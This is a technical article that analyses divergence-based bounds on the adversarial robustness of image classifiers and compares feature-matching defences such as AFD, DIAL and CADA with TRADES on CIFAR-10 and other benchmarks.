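In their experiments the method reduces overfitting, but the theorem is hard to apply to real images. The probability is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds $m\log(4/\delta)/n$. Liu and colleagues argue that $m$ is manageable because images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes $5^{26}$ (about $10^{18}$) cubes of side 0.2, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Unless real images occupy far fewer of these cubes, $\gamma$ has to be extremely large. Even at $\gamma=3$, the adversary may put 95 percent of the probability on the worst inputs in the whole space.

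### Why an average certifies no single input

Suppose the statistical problems were solved, and a network had an average clean cross-entropy of 0.19 and a loss slope of 5. For attacks of size 0.01, the Wasserstein bound on the average loss is $0.19 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.24$. A misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because its true class gets a probability of at most one half. So at most $0.24/0.693$, or about 35 percent, of inputs can be misclassified under attack. This guarantee applies to the population and doesn't identify which inputs are misclassified.

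The same slope also certifies single images when it is applied to each image's loss instead of the average. An attack of size 0.01 raises the loss of any image by at most 0.05, so if an image's clean loss is below 0.643, its loss under attack stays below $\log2$ and its predicted label can't change. When the true label is unknown, one computes the loss against the predicted label instead. This is a margin certificate in units of loss. It doesn't cover an image with a clean loss of 0.66, even if the average loss over the other images is low.

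## How does the bound change when distributions are compared in a hidden layer?

An encoder can map different inputs to the same features, and it can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs. Only the first effect can change total variation and KL divergence, while both can change the Wasserstein distance. Comparing distributions in a hidden layer instead of at the input can therefore make one distance smaller and another larger.

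Write $P$ and $Q$ for the clean and attacked input distributions, and $g_\sharp P$ and $g_\sharp Q$ for the distributions of their features. Any event about features is also an event about inputs, because the features fall in a region $B$ exactly when the input falls in $g^{-1}(B)$. So

$$TV(g_\sharp P,g_\sharp Q)=\sup_B\big|P(g^{-1}(B))-Q(g^{-1}(B))\big|\le\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=TV(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the sets $g^{-1}(B)$ are only some of the events $A$ on inputs. If the encoder maps different inputs to different features, total variation stays the same.

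For KL divergence, compare the features first and then the inputs that share those features. The chain rule for KL gives

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=KL(g_\sharp P\,\|\,g_\sharp Q)+\mathbb E_{z\sim g_\sharp P}\Big[KL\big(P(x\mid z)\,\|\,Q(x\mid z)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the divergence between features can't exceed the divergence between inputs. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) uses this argument, which also covers encoders that add noise. The result is a case of the data-processing inequality. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) uses the version for total variation, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states the inequality for all f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and KL.

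The Wasserstein distance has no such ceiling at its input value. Let $\gamma$ be the cheapest transport plan between $P$ and $Q$, and let $L_g$ be the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Passing each pair $(x,x')$ through the encoder gives a transport plan between the feature distributions, though perhaps not the cheapest one. Therefore

$$W_1(g_\sharp P,g_\sharp Q)\le\mathbb E_\gamma\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L_g\,\mathbb E_\gamma\|x-x'\|=L_g\,W_1(P,Q).$$

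In the earlier example, clean data is split between 0 and 1 and an attack shifts every point by 0.01, which shows how differently the distances can behave.

| Encoder | $L_g$ | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Limit, $L_g\times0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw inputs) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiplies by 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 between 0 and 0.01, flat elsewhere | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
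| Rises from 0 to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, flat elsewhere | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The encoder with the steep rise at 0 gives the clean point at 0 the feature 0, and the other three points (one clean, two attacked) the feature 1. This multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 50 and halves the total variation. The encoder that rises between 0.4 and 0.6 removes this attack, since it gives each attacked point the same feature as its clean original.

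Applying the Wasserstein inequality to a real network requires a finite $L_g$, which ordinary transformers don't have. In *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) add a training penalty on how fast the hidden state changes through the network. They prove that the exact optimum of the penalized problem has Lipschitz constant $L(1-TL^2/\lambda)^{-1}$, where $L$ is the norm of the output layer's weights, $T$ plays the role of depth and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $L=T=1$, raising $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 2 lowers the constant from 5 to 2. But training only approximates this optimum, and the experiments measured test loss and accuracy, not resistance to attacks.

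### Multiplying every feature by ten

Take a network whose encoder ends in a layer of ReLUs. Multiply that layer's weights and biases by 10, and divide the weights of the head's first layer by 10. A ReLU passes a positive factor straight through, so the new encoder is $g'(x)=10\,g(x)$, the new head is $h'(z)=h(z/10)$, and

$$h'(g'(x))=h\big(10\,g(x)/10\big)=h(g(x)).$$

As in the earlier example with a factor of 100, this changes the distances between features but not the predictions. The Wasserstein distance between clean and attacked features becomes ten times as large. Total variation and KL divergence don't change, because the new encoder merges the same inputs as the old one.

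The head makes up for the difference. Let $L_h$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the features. The argument that gave "loss slope times radius" for inputs also works for features, as long as the transport plan pairs only features of images with the same label:

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb E_P[\ell]+L_h\,W_1(g_\sharp P,g_\sharp Q).$$

If the latent distance is 0.05 and $L_h$ is 2, the attack raises the average loss by at most 0.1. After the rescaling, the distance is 0.5 and $L_h$ is 0.2, so the bound is still 0.1. A latent distance of 0.05 in one network and 0.5 in another is therefore no evidence about which is more robust.

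Rescaling every latent feature by the same factor leaves the product of latent distance and the head's steepest slope unchanged, but rescaling features by different factors can change it. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the encoder leaves them unchanged, and the loss is steepest in the vertical direction, with slope 1. An attack that shifts every input horizontally by 0.01 then has a bound of 0.01. Now let the encoder multiply the horizontal coordinate by 10 and divide the vertical one by 10, and let the head undo both. The latent distance rises to 0.1 and the head's steepest slope to 10, so the bound is 1, although no prediction has changed. Both bounds are valid, but the second is a hundred times looser. So even ranking two networks by the product only compares what one can prove about them, which may differ from how robust they are.

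The bound also depends on the type of head. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the usual linear head, which scores each class by an inner product with a class vector, with a head that picks the class whose centre is nearest. It compares relative changes in their outputs, which don't depend on the scale of the features. Features made an average angle of about 67 degrees with their own class's vector in a standard ImageNet network, and about 74 degrees in a network trained with the distance head. At these angles, Wang's formulas imply that a change one tenth as long as the feature vector can change the linear score by up to 25 percent, but the distance to the class centre by at most about 10 percent. This doesn't make the distance head two and a half times as robust, because the classes may also lie closer together in relative terms. Wang finds that this lower sensitivity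 also makes distance heads worse at telling classes apart.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Total variation and KL between latent distributions cannot be estimated for a bound by comparing samples directly. Two finite samples of features rarely have a point in common, so the samples themselves have total variation 1 and infinite KL, however similar the distributions behind them are. Kan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein distances. The HΔH-divergence avoids the problem by counting only the differences that a limited class of classifiers can detect.

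*Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, by Pouya Bashivan and colleagues, applies this divergence to the features of clean and attacked images. With $\mathcal H$ a class of heads and $R$ the error rate, the bound is

$$R_Q(h\circ g)\le R_P(h\circ g)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(g_\sharp P,g_\sharp Q)+c.$$

The first term on the right is the error on clean images, which anyone can estimate from a labelled test set. The divergence term limits how much more often two heads can disagree on attacked features than on clean ones. The constant $c$, in the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues from which the bound comes, is the lowest total error that any single head in $\mathcal H$ can reach on the two distributions:

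$$c=\min_{h^*\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h^*\circ g)+R_Q(h^*\circ g)\big].$$

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the head that achieves this minimum. If $h$ is wrong on an attacked image, then either $h^*$ is wrong on it too or the two heads disagree, so

$$R_Q(h\circ g)\le R_Q(h^*\circ g)+\Pr_Q[h\ne h^*].$$

Replacing the attacked features with clean ones changes the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree by at most $\tfrac12d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, by the definition of the divergence. On clean images, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h\ne h^*]\le R_P(h\circ g)+R_P(h^*\circ g)$. Adding these terms gives the bound, where $c$ is the sum of the two errors of $h^*$.

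For example, if the clean error is 14 percent, the divergence is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.06, at most 14 + 20 + 6 = 40 percent of attacked images are misclassified. The region where two heads disagree is an event in feature space, so half the divergence never exceeds the total variation between the features, and it can be far smaller if $\mathcal H$ contains only simple heads. Assuming that attacks preserve the true labels doesn't remove $c$, as it does the constant in the $L^1$ bound on raw inputs. The value of $c$ depends on the encoder and, as Zhao warns, can grow even while the divergence shrinks.

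### Training against a discriminator

Checking every pair of heads is infeasible, so Bashivan and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a discriminator, a second classifier that predicts whether a feature vector came from a clean or an attacked image. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of its accuracies on clean and on attacked features, each written as a fraction. The estimated divergence is $2(\alpha-1)$. A discriminator with 75 percent accuracy on each kind has $\alpha=1.5$, which gives an estimate of 1 and adds 0.5 to the bound, while one that performs at chance has $\alpha=1$ and adds nothing.

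The estimate can replace the divergence only if the discriminator can reproduce the disagreements between two heads, which may be more complicated than either head. Suppose features lie on a line, with half the clean ones at 0, half at 2, and all the attacked ones at 1. A discriminator with a single threshold reaches at most $\alpha=1.5$, which gives an estimate of 1. But two heads, one with a threshold at 0.5 and the other at 1.5, can disagree on all the attacked features and none of the clean ones, so the true divergence is 2. Bashivan and colleagues use a discriminator with three hidden layers for a head with one linear layer, which makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

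AFD, as they call the method, starts each round of training by attacking a batch of images. It then makes three updates:

1. The encoder and head learn to classify the clean images.
2. The discriminator learns to tell clean features from attacked ones.
3. The encoder changes so that the discriminator mistakes the attacked features for clean ones.

The head never trains directly on attacked images. The discriminator also receives the true label, so the encoder has to make an attacked 3 look like a clean 3, not just like any clean digit. A normalization layer at the end of the encoder keeps the features at a standard scale.

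Bashivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on four datasets: MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and reduced images from Tiny-ImageNet. They generated the training attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image slightly to raise the loss and then moves it back inside the permitted budget. The budget on CIFAR was 0.031 per pixel, or about 8/255. They tested the networks against nine attacks and compared the networks with ones trained by ordinary adversarial training and by TRADES, which penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version.

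On CIFAR-10, the better of two versions of AFD correctly classified 59.4 percent of images under PGD, compared with 53.3 percent for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, AFD fell to 37.3 percent and TRADES only to 43.5 percent. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which works without gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Their settings are fixed, and an image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four fail.

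The pattern was similar on the other datasets except MNIST, the easiest, where AFD reached 90.1 percent under AutoAttack, about the same as adversarial training. AFD reached 18.0 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.1 for TRADES, and 9.5 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 12.6. However, AFD kept more accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, 47.7 percent against 37.7, and its training took only 4 percent longer than TRADES on CIFAR-10.

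These results also imply a minimum value for the bound. On CIFAR-10, AFD's error rate was 14.1 percent on clean images and 62.7 percent under AutoAttack. The inequality is a theorem, so even after training against the discriminator, half the divergence plus $c$ must be at least the difference between these rates, 0.486, for AutoAttack's images (leaving aside sampling error in the test set).

Bashivan and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator on MNIST with a direct penalty on the average distance between each image's clean and attacked features. Robust accuracy was only about 80 percent, and the robustness carried over poorly to stronger attacks and to other kinds of attack. This suggests that the two training goals lead to different encoders, although the evidence is limited to one experiment on the easiest dataset.

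### DIAL and class-aware domain adaptation

*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) combines a discriminator with adversarial training in a method called DIAL, which sends the features to both the usual head and a domain classifier. A gradient reversal layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. The same update therefore improves the domain classifier while training the encoder to produce features that are less useful to it. Unlike AFD, DIAL also has a loss on the predictions for attacked images.

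The theory uses the discrepancy distance,

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\mathbb E_P[\ell(h,h')]-\mathbb E_Q[\ell(h,h')]\big|,$$

where $\ell(h,h')$ measures how much two classifiers' outputs differ. If $\ell$ is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. Other losses are possible too, for instance when the outputs are numbers instead of labels.

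Let $h_P$ be the best classifier in $\mathcal H$ for clean data and $h_Q$ the best for attacked data. The bound on the loss of $h$ under attack has four terms: the loss of $h_Q$ on attacked data, the difference between $h$ and $h_P$ on clean data, the difference between $h_P$ and $h_Q$ on clean data, and the discrepancy. The third term is large when accuracy and robustness require different classifiers. In the AFD bound, this conflict is part of $c$.

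The link between this theorem and the training method is loose. Levi and colleagues define the discrepancy on inputs, where $\mathcal H$ contains whole classifiers. If $\mathcal H$ is fixed, changing the encoder can affect the discrepancy only through the perturbations the attack finds. Matching features reduces the discrepancy directly only if every classifier in $\mathcal H$ uses the current encoder, but then the bound's other terms also depend on the encoder. The proof also needs a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as the error rate does, but training uses cross-entropy, which doesn't.

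DIAL's gains are modest and mostly hold up under AutoAttack. With a larger network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031, the version closest to TRADES reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 53.1 for TRADES itself. It reached 51.0 percent on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, compared with 45.3 for ordinary adversarial training, and 25.9 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.1. Removing the domain classifier from this version leaves exactly TRADES, so comparing the two isolates the effect of matching the features. On CIFAR-10, the domain classifier added 1.9 points of accuracy under PGD and 0.3 points on clean images. Most of the robustness evidently comes from training on attacked images. A version that also perturbs the network's weights during training reached 56.8 percent under AutoAttack, 0.6 points more than TRADES with the same addition.

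A discriminator that receives only features may fail to separate attacked images from clean ones even when attacked cats have the features of clean dogs, as long as the overall mixture of features matches. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called CADA, which adds a second discriminator output that predicts the true class of an attacked image and trains the encoder to make that prediction easy. The paper's theory uses the $\mathcal H$-divergence, which measures how well one classifier can separate clean from attacked features, whereas the HΔH-divergence is based on disagreements between two classifiers.

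Hou and colleagues report 71.6 percent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, nearly 17 points more than TRADES. They report 98.1 percent on MNIST, about 2 points more than the best competitor, and 29.4 percent on CIFAR-100, a lead of only 0.1 points. Their comparison includes PGD and two simpler gradient attacks but not AutoAttack.

The PGD attack in this comparison appears to have been weak. The basic iterative method is nearly the same attack without the random starting point, and Hou and colleagues describe it as the weaker of the two. Yet it reduced the accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 to 40.5 percent, while PGD reduced it only to 54.9. On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training scored 71.9 percent under the basic method and 94.6 under PGD. Because PGD missed so many successful perturbations, its results can't show that CADA's 71.6 percent is close to the true figure, although CADA did about equally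 well under both attacks.

### How the figures compare with current ones

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on networks of the size that AFD and CADA used, and the table lists them beside the older results. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with a budget of about 8/255 per pixel. The number of PGD steps varies between studies, so comparisons are more reliable within a study than across studies.

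| Study and network | Method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 85.9 | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| | TRADES | 81.9 | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| | AFD | 86.0 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Hou and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.2 | 54.9 | – |
| | CADA | 86.6 | 71.6 | – |
| Levi and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | 53.1 |
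| | DIAL | 85.3 | 58.4 | 53.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.9 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| | TRADES | 79.7 | 52.1 | 47.6 |
| | Their method | 83.7 | 54.6 | 47.9 |

Ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18 scores 10.6 points higher under AutoAttack in the 2026 study than in the AFD study, so some of AFD's apparent advantage under PGD may come from poorly trained baselines. The best version of the 2026 method on a PreActResNet-18 reaches only 51.7 percent under AutoAttack, which is another reason to doubt that CADA's 71.6 percent would hold up under a stronger test.

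The leading networks now do much better, partly because they are much larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 average 53.4 percent accuracy under attack, so DIAL is about average and AFD is far below average. The best model, a WideResNet-94-16, reaches 75.3 percent under attack and 93.6 percent on clean images. Average accuracy under attack is 32.1 percent on CIFAR-100, and 46.7 percent on ImageNet with the smaller budget of 4/255.

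Researchers no longer agree that features should stay unchanged under attack. Wang and colleagues argue that features should move in proportion to the change in the input, provided that the label stays the same. In their ResNet-18 comparison, their method beats the best competitor by only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, about as much as results vary between training runs, so the results don't settle the matter. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses a new divergence to derive a bound for models that must resist attacks on data from a new domain.

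### One attack or every attack

The domain-adaptation bound holds separately for each attack. Let $Q_a$ be the distribution that attack $a$ produces and $c_a$ the corresponding constant. Adversarial risk concerns the worst permitted attack, so bounding it requires

$$\sup_a R_{Q_a}(h\circ g)\le R_P(h\circ g)+\sup_a\Big[\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(g_\sharp P,g_\sharp Q_a)+c_a\Big].$$

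A discriminator trained on PGD images estimates the divergence for one attack $a$. Even for that attack, the estimate can be too low, because the proof requires the best discriminator in the class and training isn't guaranteed to find it. For example, the trained discriminator might be right 60 percent of the time when another in the class would be right 90 percent of the time.

Bashivan and colleagues argue that AFD minimizes a conservative upper bound on the adversarial error, while adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound. This would hold if AFD could compute the divergence for the worst attack. In practice, both methods train on images from PGD, which may not find the worst attack, so both can underestimate the adversarial error.

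The encoder can even benefit from this. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied ImageNet networks trained on an attack that takes a single gradient step. A network could meet this training objective either by becoming robust or by distorting its own gradients so that the attack found only weak perturbations, and these networks learned to distort their gradients. On an ordinary network, the single-step attack achieved 19 percent of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the adversarially trained one it achieved only 7 percent. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6 percent of images when the perturbations were computed on it, and 36.3 percent when they were copied from a different, undefended network.

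An encoder trained against a discriminator can also lower the estimated divergence without becoming more robust. If PGD produces weaker perturbations, the attacked features look more like clean ones and the estimate falls. AFD's drop of 22 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 10 for TRADES, would fit this explanation, although the published experiments don't establish the cause.

Bashivan and colleagues tested whether the estimate carries over to other attacks and budgets, using a discriminator trained on PGD images from CIFAR-10. The estimated divergence closely tracked the gap between clean and adversarial error. This is evidence that the discriminator had learned something general about attacked features, but it covers only the attacks they tried, and they acknowledge that there is no guarantee for others. Tramèr and colleagues prove a result that covers future attacks, but only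 if the attacker cannot adapt to the network and the attacks are on average not much stronger than those used in training. The second condition is hard to check before seeing the attack.

A Lipschitz constant for the encoder isn't enough to bound the HΔH-divergence between clean and attacked features. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses this divergence in a bound for fine-tuned vision-language models, and limits the divergence by a Lipschitz constant times the differences between the class means and covariances. But if clean features form one tight cluster and attacked features form another 0.01 away, a linear head can separate them. The divergence is then 2, its maximum, even though the means are only 0.01 apart and the covariances can be equal. A bound of this kind also needs an assumption about how sharply the heads can distinguish nearby features.

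With the Wasserstein distance, the assumption is that the head's slope is at most $L_h$. Any attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the feature distribution by at most $L_g\varepsilon$, so it can raise the average loss by at most $L_hL_g\varepsilon$. With $L_g=5$, $L_h=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 0.1, which can be computed without running an attack. As with the bound on inputs, though, worst-case slopes can make the limit very loose.

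## Can clean and attacked features match while the classifier fails?

The distributions of clean and attacked features can match exactly even when the classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common. The encoder gives every clean image of class A the feature −1 and every clean image of class B the feature +1. The head predicts A for negative features and B for positive ones, so it classifies every clean image correctly. An attack then moves the feature of every A image to +1 and the feature of every B image to −1, so the head misclassifies all of them. Half the attacked features are at −1 and half at +1, just like the clean ones. Total variation, KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the HΔH-divergence between the two distributions are therefore all 0, while the paired displacement is 2 for every image.

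The domain-adaptation bound still holds, because of its constant $c$, the lowest total of clean and attacked error that any single head can reach. At −1, the clean images are all A and the attacked ones are all B, so whichever label a head gives there, it is wrong about one of the two groups. The same goes for +1. Every head's clean and attacked errors therefore add up to 1, and the bound reads

$$\underbrace{1}_{R_Q}\;\le\;\underbrace{0}_{R_P}+\underbrace{0}_{\frac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}}+\underbrace{1}_{c}.$$

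An error rate never exceeds 1, so this inequality gives no information. If the attack swaps only 30 percent of each class, the attacked error is 0.3, the divergence is still 0, and $c$ is 0.3. The attack's whole effect on the bound is in $c$, which training against a discriminator doesn't measure.

### Why the swap needs an encoder

If an attack preserves the true labels and the clean and attacked raw inputs have the same distribution, the $L^1$ bound gives every classifier the same error rate on both. With an encoder, the clean and attacked features can match while the classifier fails, because the encoder can map inputs of different classes to the same feature.

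For example, suppose each input has two coordinates. Clean inputs of class A are at (−1, −0.01) and those of class B are at (1, 0.01). The attacker may move an input by 0.02, which is enough to flip the sign of the second coordinate but barely changes the first. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate, before and after the attack. The table compares three choices of features, each with a linear head.

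| What the head receives | Half the divergence | $c$ | Highest attacked error of any head with no clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| The first coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The second coordinate, times 100 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

If the features include both coordinates, one head can use the first and another the second. These heads agree on all clean images and disagree on all attacked ones, so the divergence is at its maximum. Dropping the second coordinate gives a perfectly robust classifier and dropping the first gives the swap, but either change reduces the divergence to 0. The clean error is also 0 in both cases, so a training method based only on these two quantities can't distinguish between them.

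This example is a small-attack version of one in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019). In that paper's example, the source domain fills two opposite quadrants of a square, the target domain fills the other two, and the label depends on the vertical coordinate. The two domains have the same distribution along either coordinate, and either coordinate alone is enough to classify the source without error. On the target, the classifier that uses the vertical coordinate makes no errors, while the one that uses the horizontal coordinate misclassifies every point.

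The derivation in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* excludes this case by assuming that a single rule recovers the true label from the features of both clean and attacked images. If such a rule exists and the head can express it, $c$ is 0. The swap has no such rule, because the feature −1 belongs to A before the attack and to B after it. The paper correctly describes $c$ as constant with respect to the head, but AFD also trains the encoder, and $c$ changes with the encoder.

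Parts of the swap do occur in real networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews an attack by Sabour and colleagues that slightly changes one image to make its hidden features resemble those of a chosen image from another class. When Sabour's group turned the attacked image's features back into pictures, the pictures looked like the chosen image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the features of attacked ImageNet images. Many were far from those of real images in their original class, and most were closer to the attacker's target class than two classes are to each other on average. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) also found it easy to construct pairs of images with very different content but nearly identical features in the second-to-last layer.

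These results are about individual images. A full swap also requires the attacked images' features to fall among the clean features in the right proportions, and none of the three papers shows that. Ordinary attacks tend to leave traces that a detector can find, but training the encoder against a discriminator removes them, so it could bring a network closer to a swap than ordinary training would.

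### How the constant grows

Johansson and colleagues prove that fixing an encoder can't increase the divergence or decrease the constant $c$. Let $\mathcal H$ contain every classifier that some permitted encoder and head can form together. Fixing the encoder leaves only some of these classifiers. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of the remaining classifiers, and $c$ is a minimum over them. Both single-coordinate encoders in the table lower the divergence (after halving) from 1 to 0, and one of them raises $c$ from 0 to 1.

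There is some evidence that this happens in ordinary domain adaptation. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the best joint error was much higher on features from DANN, the gradient-reversal method on which DIAL is based, than on features from a standard pre-trained ResNet-50. The papers on AFD, DIAL and CADA report no comparable measurement for clean and attacked images.

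Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, study models that face a new domain and an attacker at once. They write the ideal joint error as a function of the encoder and take the worst case over all permitted attacks. They warn that this error may then be larger than in ordinary domain adaptation, where researchers usually assume it is small for any reasonable encoder. In their experiments, training that also tried to control this error typically did better than training that controlled only the source error and the divergence. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) still treats the ideal joint error as sufficiently small.

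### A bound based on support and invertibility

Johansson and colleagues propose a different bound, which puts the effect of merging inputs in a term of its own. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the clean and attacked features, and let $M$ be the largest possible loss (1 for the error rate). Then

$$R_Q(h\circ g)\le\mathbb E_P\big[w(z)\,\ell(h(z),y)\big]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta .$$

The first term is the clean loss, reweighted so that features that are common under attack count for more. The weight $w(z)$ is $q(z)/p(z)$ wherever $p(z)$ is at least some chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The second term covers the places where clean data give too little guidance. It is the extra probability that attacked features put on regions where $p$ is below the threshold and $q$ is at least as large as $p$. The third is the information that the encoder has lost:

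$$\eta=\mathbb E_{z\sim g_\sharp Q}\Big[\mathbb E_{Q(y\mid z)}\,\ell(h(z),y)-\mathbb E_{P(y\mid z)}\,\ell(h(z),y)\Big].$$

At each attacked feature $z$, this compares the loss under the labels of attacked images with that feature to the loss under the labels of clean images with that feature. The proof first replaces the attacked labels with the clean ones, which contributes a term of exactly $\eta$, and then splits the remaining loss according to whether $p(z)$ reaches the threshold.

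In the swap, the first two terms are 0. At −1 the head predicts A, which is wrong for every attacked image and right for every clean one, so $\eta$ is 1 and the new bound is as uninformative as the older one. If an attack changes nothing, however, the new bound equals the clean error exactly, while the older bound still adds $c$, which is 0.10 if the best head errs on 5 percent of images. The new bound also doesn't require clean and attacked features to have equal distributions, as long as clean features are reasonably common wherever attacked ones occur.

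An invertible encoder gives different inputs different features, so each feature determines its input and therefore its label, which makes $\eta$ equal to 0. But the sets of clean and attacked images often don't overlap, and an invertible encoder keeps them separate, so the second term stays near its maximum. To reduce it, the encoder has to give some attacked inputs the same features as clean ones, and the first two terms don't ensure that those inputs have the same label.

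Johansson and colleagues tested DANN on handwritten digits. As they removed more digit classes from the target data, the heads that DANN had trained got steadily worse. When they kept the encoder and fitted a new head to the target's true labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on those labels, so the encoder had kept the information needed to classify the target. This doesn't show that $c$ was small, because $c$ is small only if one head does well on both domains. In the swap, for example, a refitted head can classify every attacked image correctly by predicting B at −1 and A at +1, but it then misclassifies every clean image.

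### Is failure unavoidable when features match?

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample much like the swap. An encoder slides two separate intervals onto each other with their labels reversed, which raises $c$ from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the total error of any classifier built on matching features, but it concerns a different problem, which arises when the classes are not equally common in the two domains.

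It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $D$. To compute it, take the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two, average the results and take the square root. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. Let $D_Y$ be this distance between the true label shares in the two domains, and $D_Z$ the distance between the features. The proof goes from the true labels in one domain to the predicted labels there, across to the predicted labels in the other domain, and on to the true labels there. The first and last steps are at most the square roots of the two error rates. The middle step is at most $D_Z$, by the data-processing inequality. Hence

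$$D_Y\le\sqrt{R_P}+D_Z+\sqrt{R_Q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_P+R_Q\ge\tfrac12\,(D_Y-D_Z)^2\ \text{ if } D_Y\ge D_Z.$$

Suppose half of a spam filter's ordinary mail is spam, and attackers send only spam. If an encoder makes the features of the two streams match, this bound implies that the two error rates sum to at least 0.16. A direct argument raises that minimum to 0.5. Because the features match, the filter must flag the same share $s$ of both streams, so its error is at least $|s-0.5|$ on ordinary mail and $1-s$ on the attackers' mail.

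In the usual robustness setting, every clean image has one attacked copy with the same label. The label shares are then equal, so $D_Y$ is 0 and the theorem gives only a lower bound of 0. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is also 0 in their own counterexample, where the errors of every head sum to 1. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) traces the general conflict between accuracy and invariance to dependence between the label and the attribute that the features should hide. Here that attribute is whether an image is clean or attacked, which is independent of the label. Features that match under attack can therefore also be accurate, as the first coordinate in the table shows, but training may instead find inaccurate features that match just as well.

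Too much matching can lower accuracy on the target when label shares differ. In the 2019 paper's experiments with DANN on three datasets of digits, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, although accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

### What class labels repair

A discriminator that takes the class into account detects the swap, because clean and attacked images of class A have different features. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* uses this kind of discriminator. In *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (2021), one discriminator predicts the domain and the class together, and the encoder learns to give attacked images features like those of clean images from the same class. CADA, the method of Hou and colleagues, has the same aim.

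Matching class by class removes the constant altogether. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$, and let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the distributions of its clean and attacked features. Then

$$R_Q(h\circ g)-R_P(h\circ g)=\sum_k\pi_k\big[Q_k(h\ne k)-P_k(h\ne k)\big]\le\sum_k\pi_k\,TV(P_k,Q_k).$$

If clean and attacked features have the same distribution within every class, the attack does not raise the error of any classifier head. In the swap, the total variation distance between clean and attacked features is 1 within each class, so a discriminator that compares them class by class can detect the failure.

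The remaining gap is between the discriminator's estimate and the true distance under every permitted attack. AFD used class-conditional discriminators, yet its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.486 higher under AutoAttack than on clean images. By the inequality above, the total variation between clean and attacked features, averaged over classes, must have been at least 0.486, apart from sampling error. AutoAttack could therefore undo much of any matching the network achieved on its training attacks.

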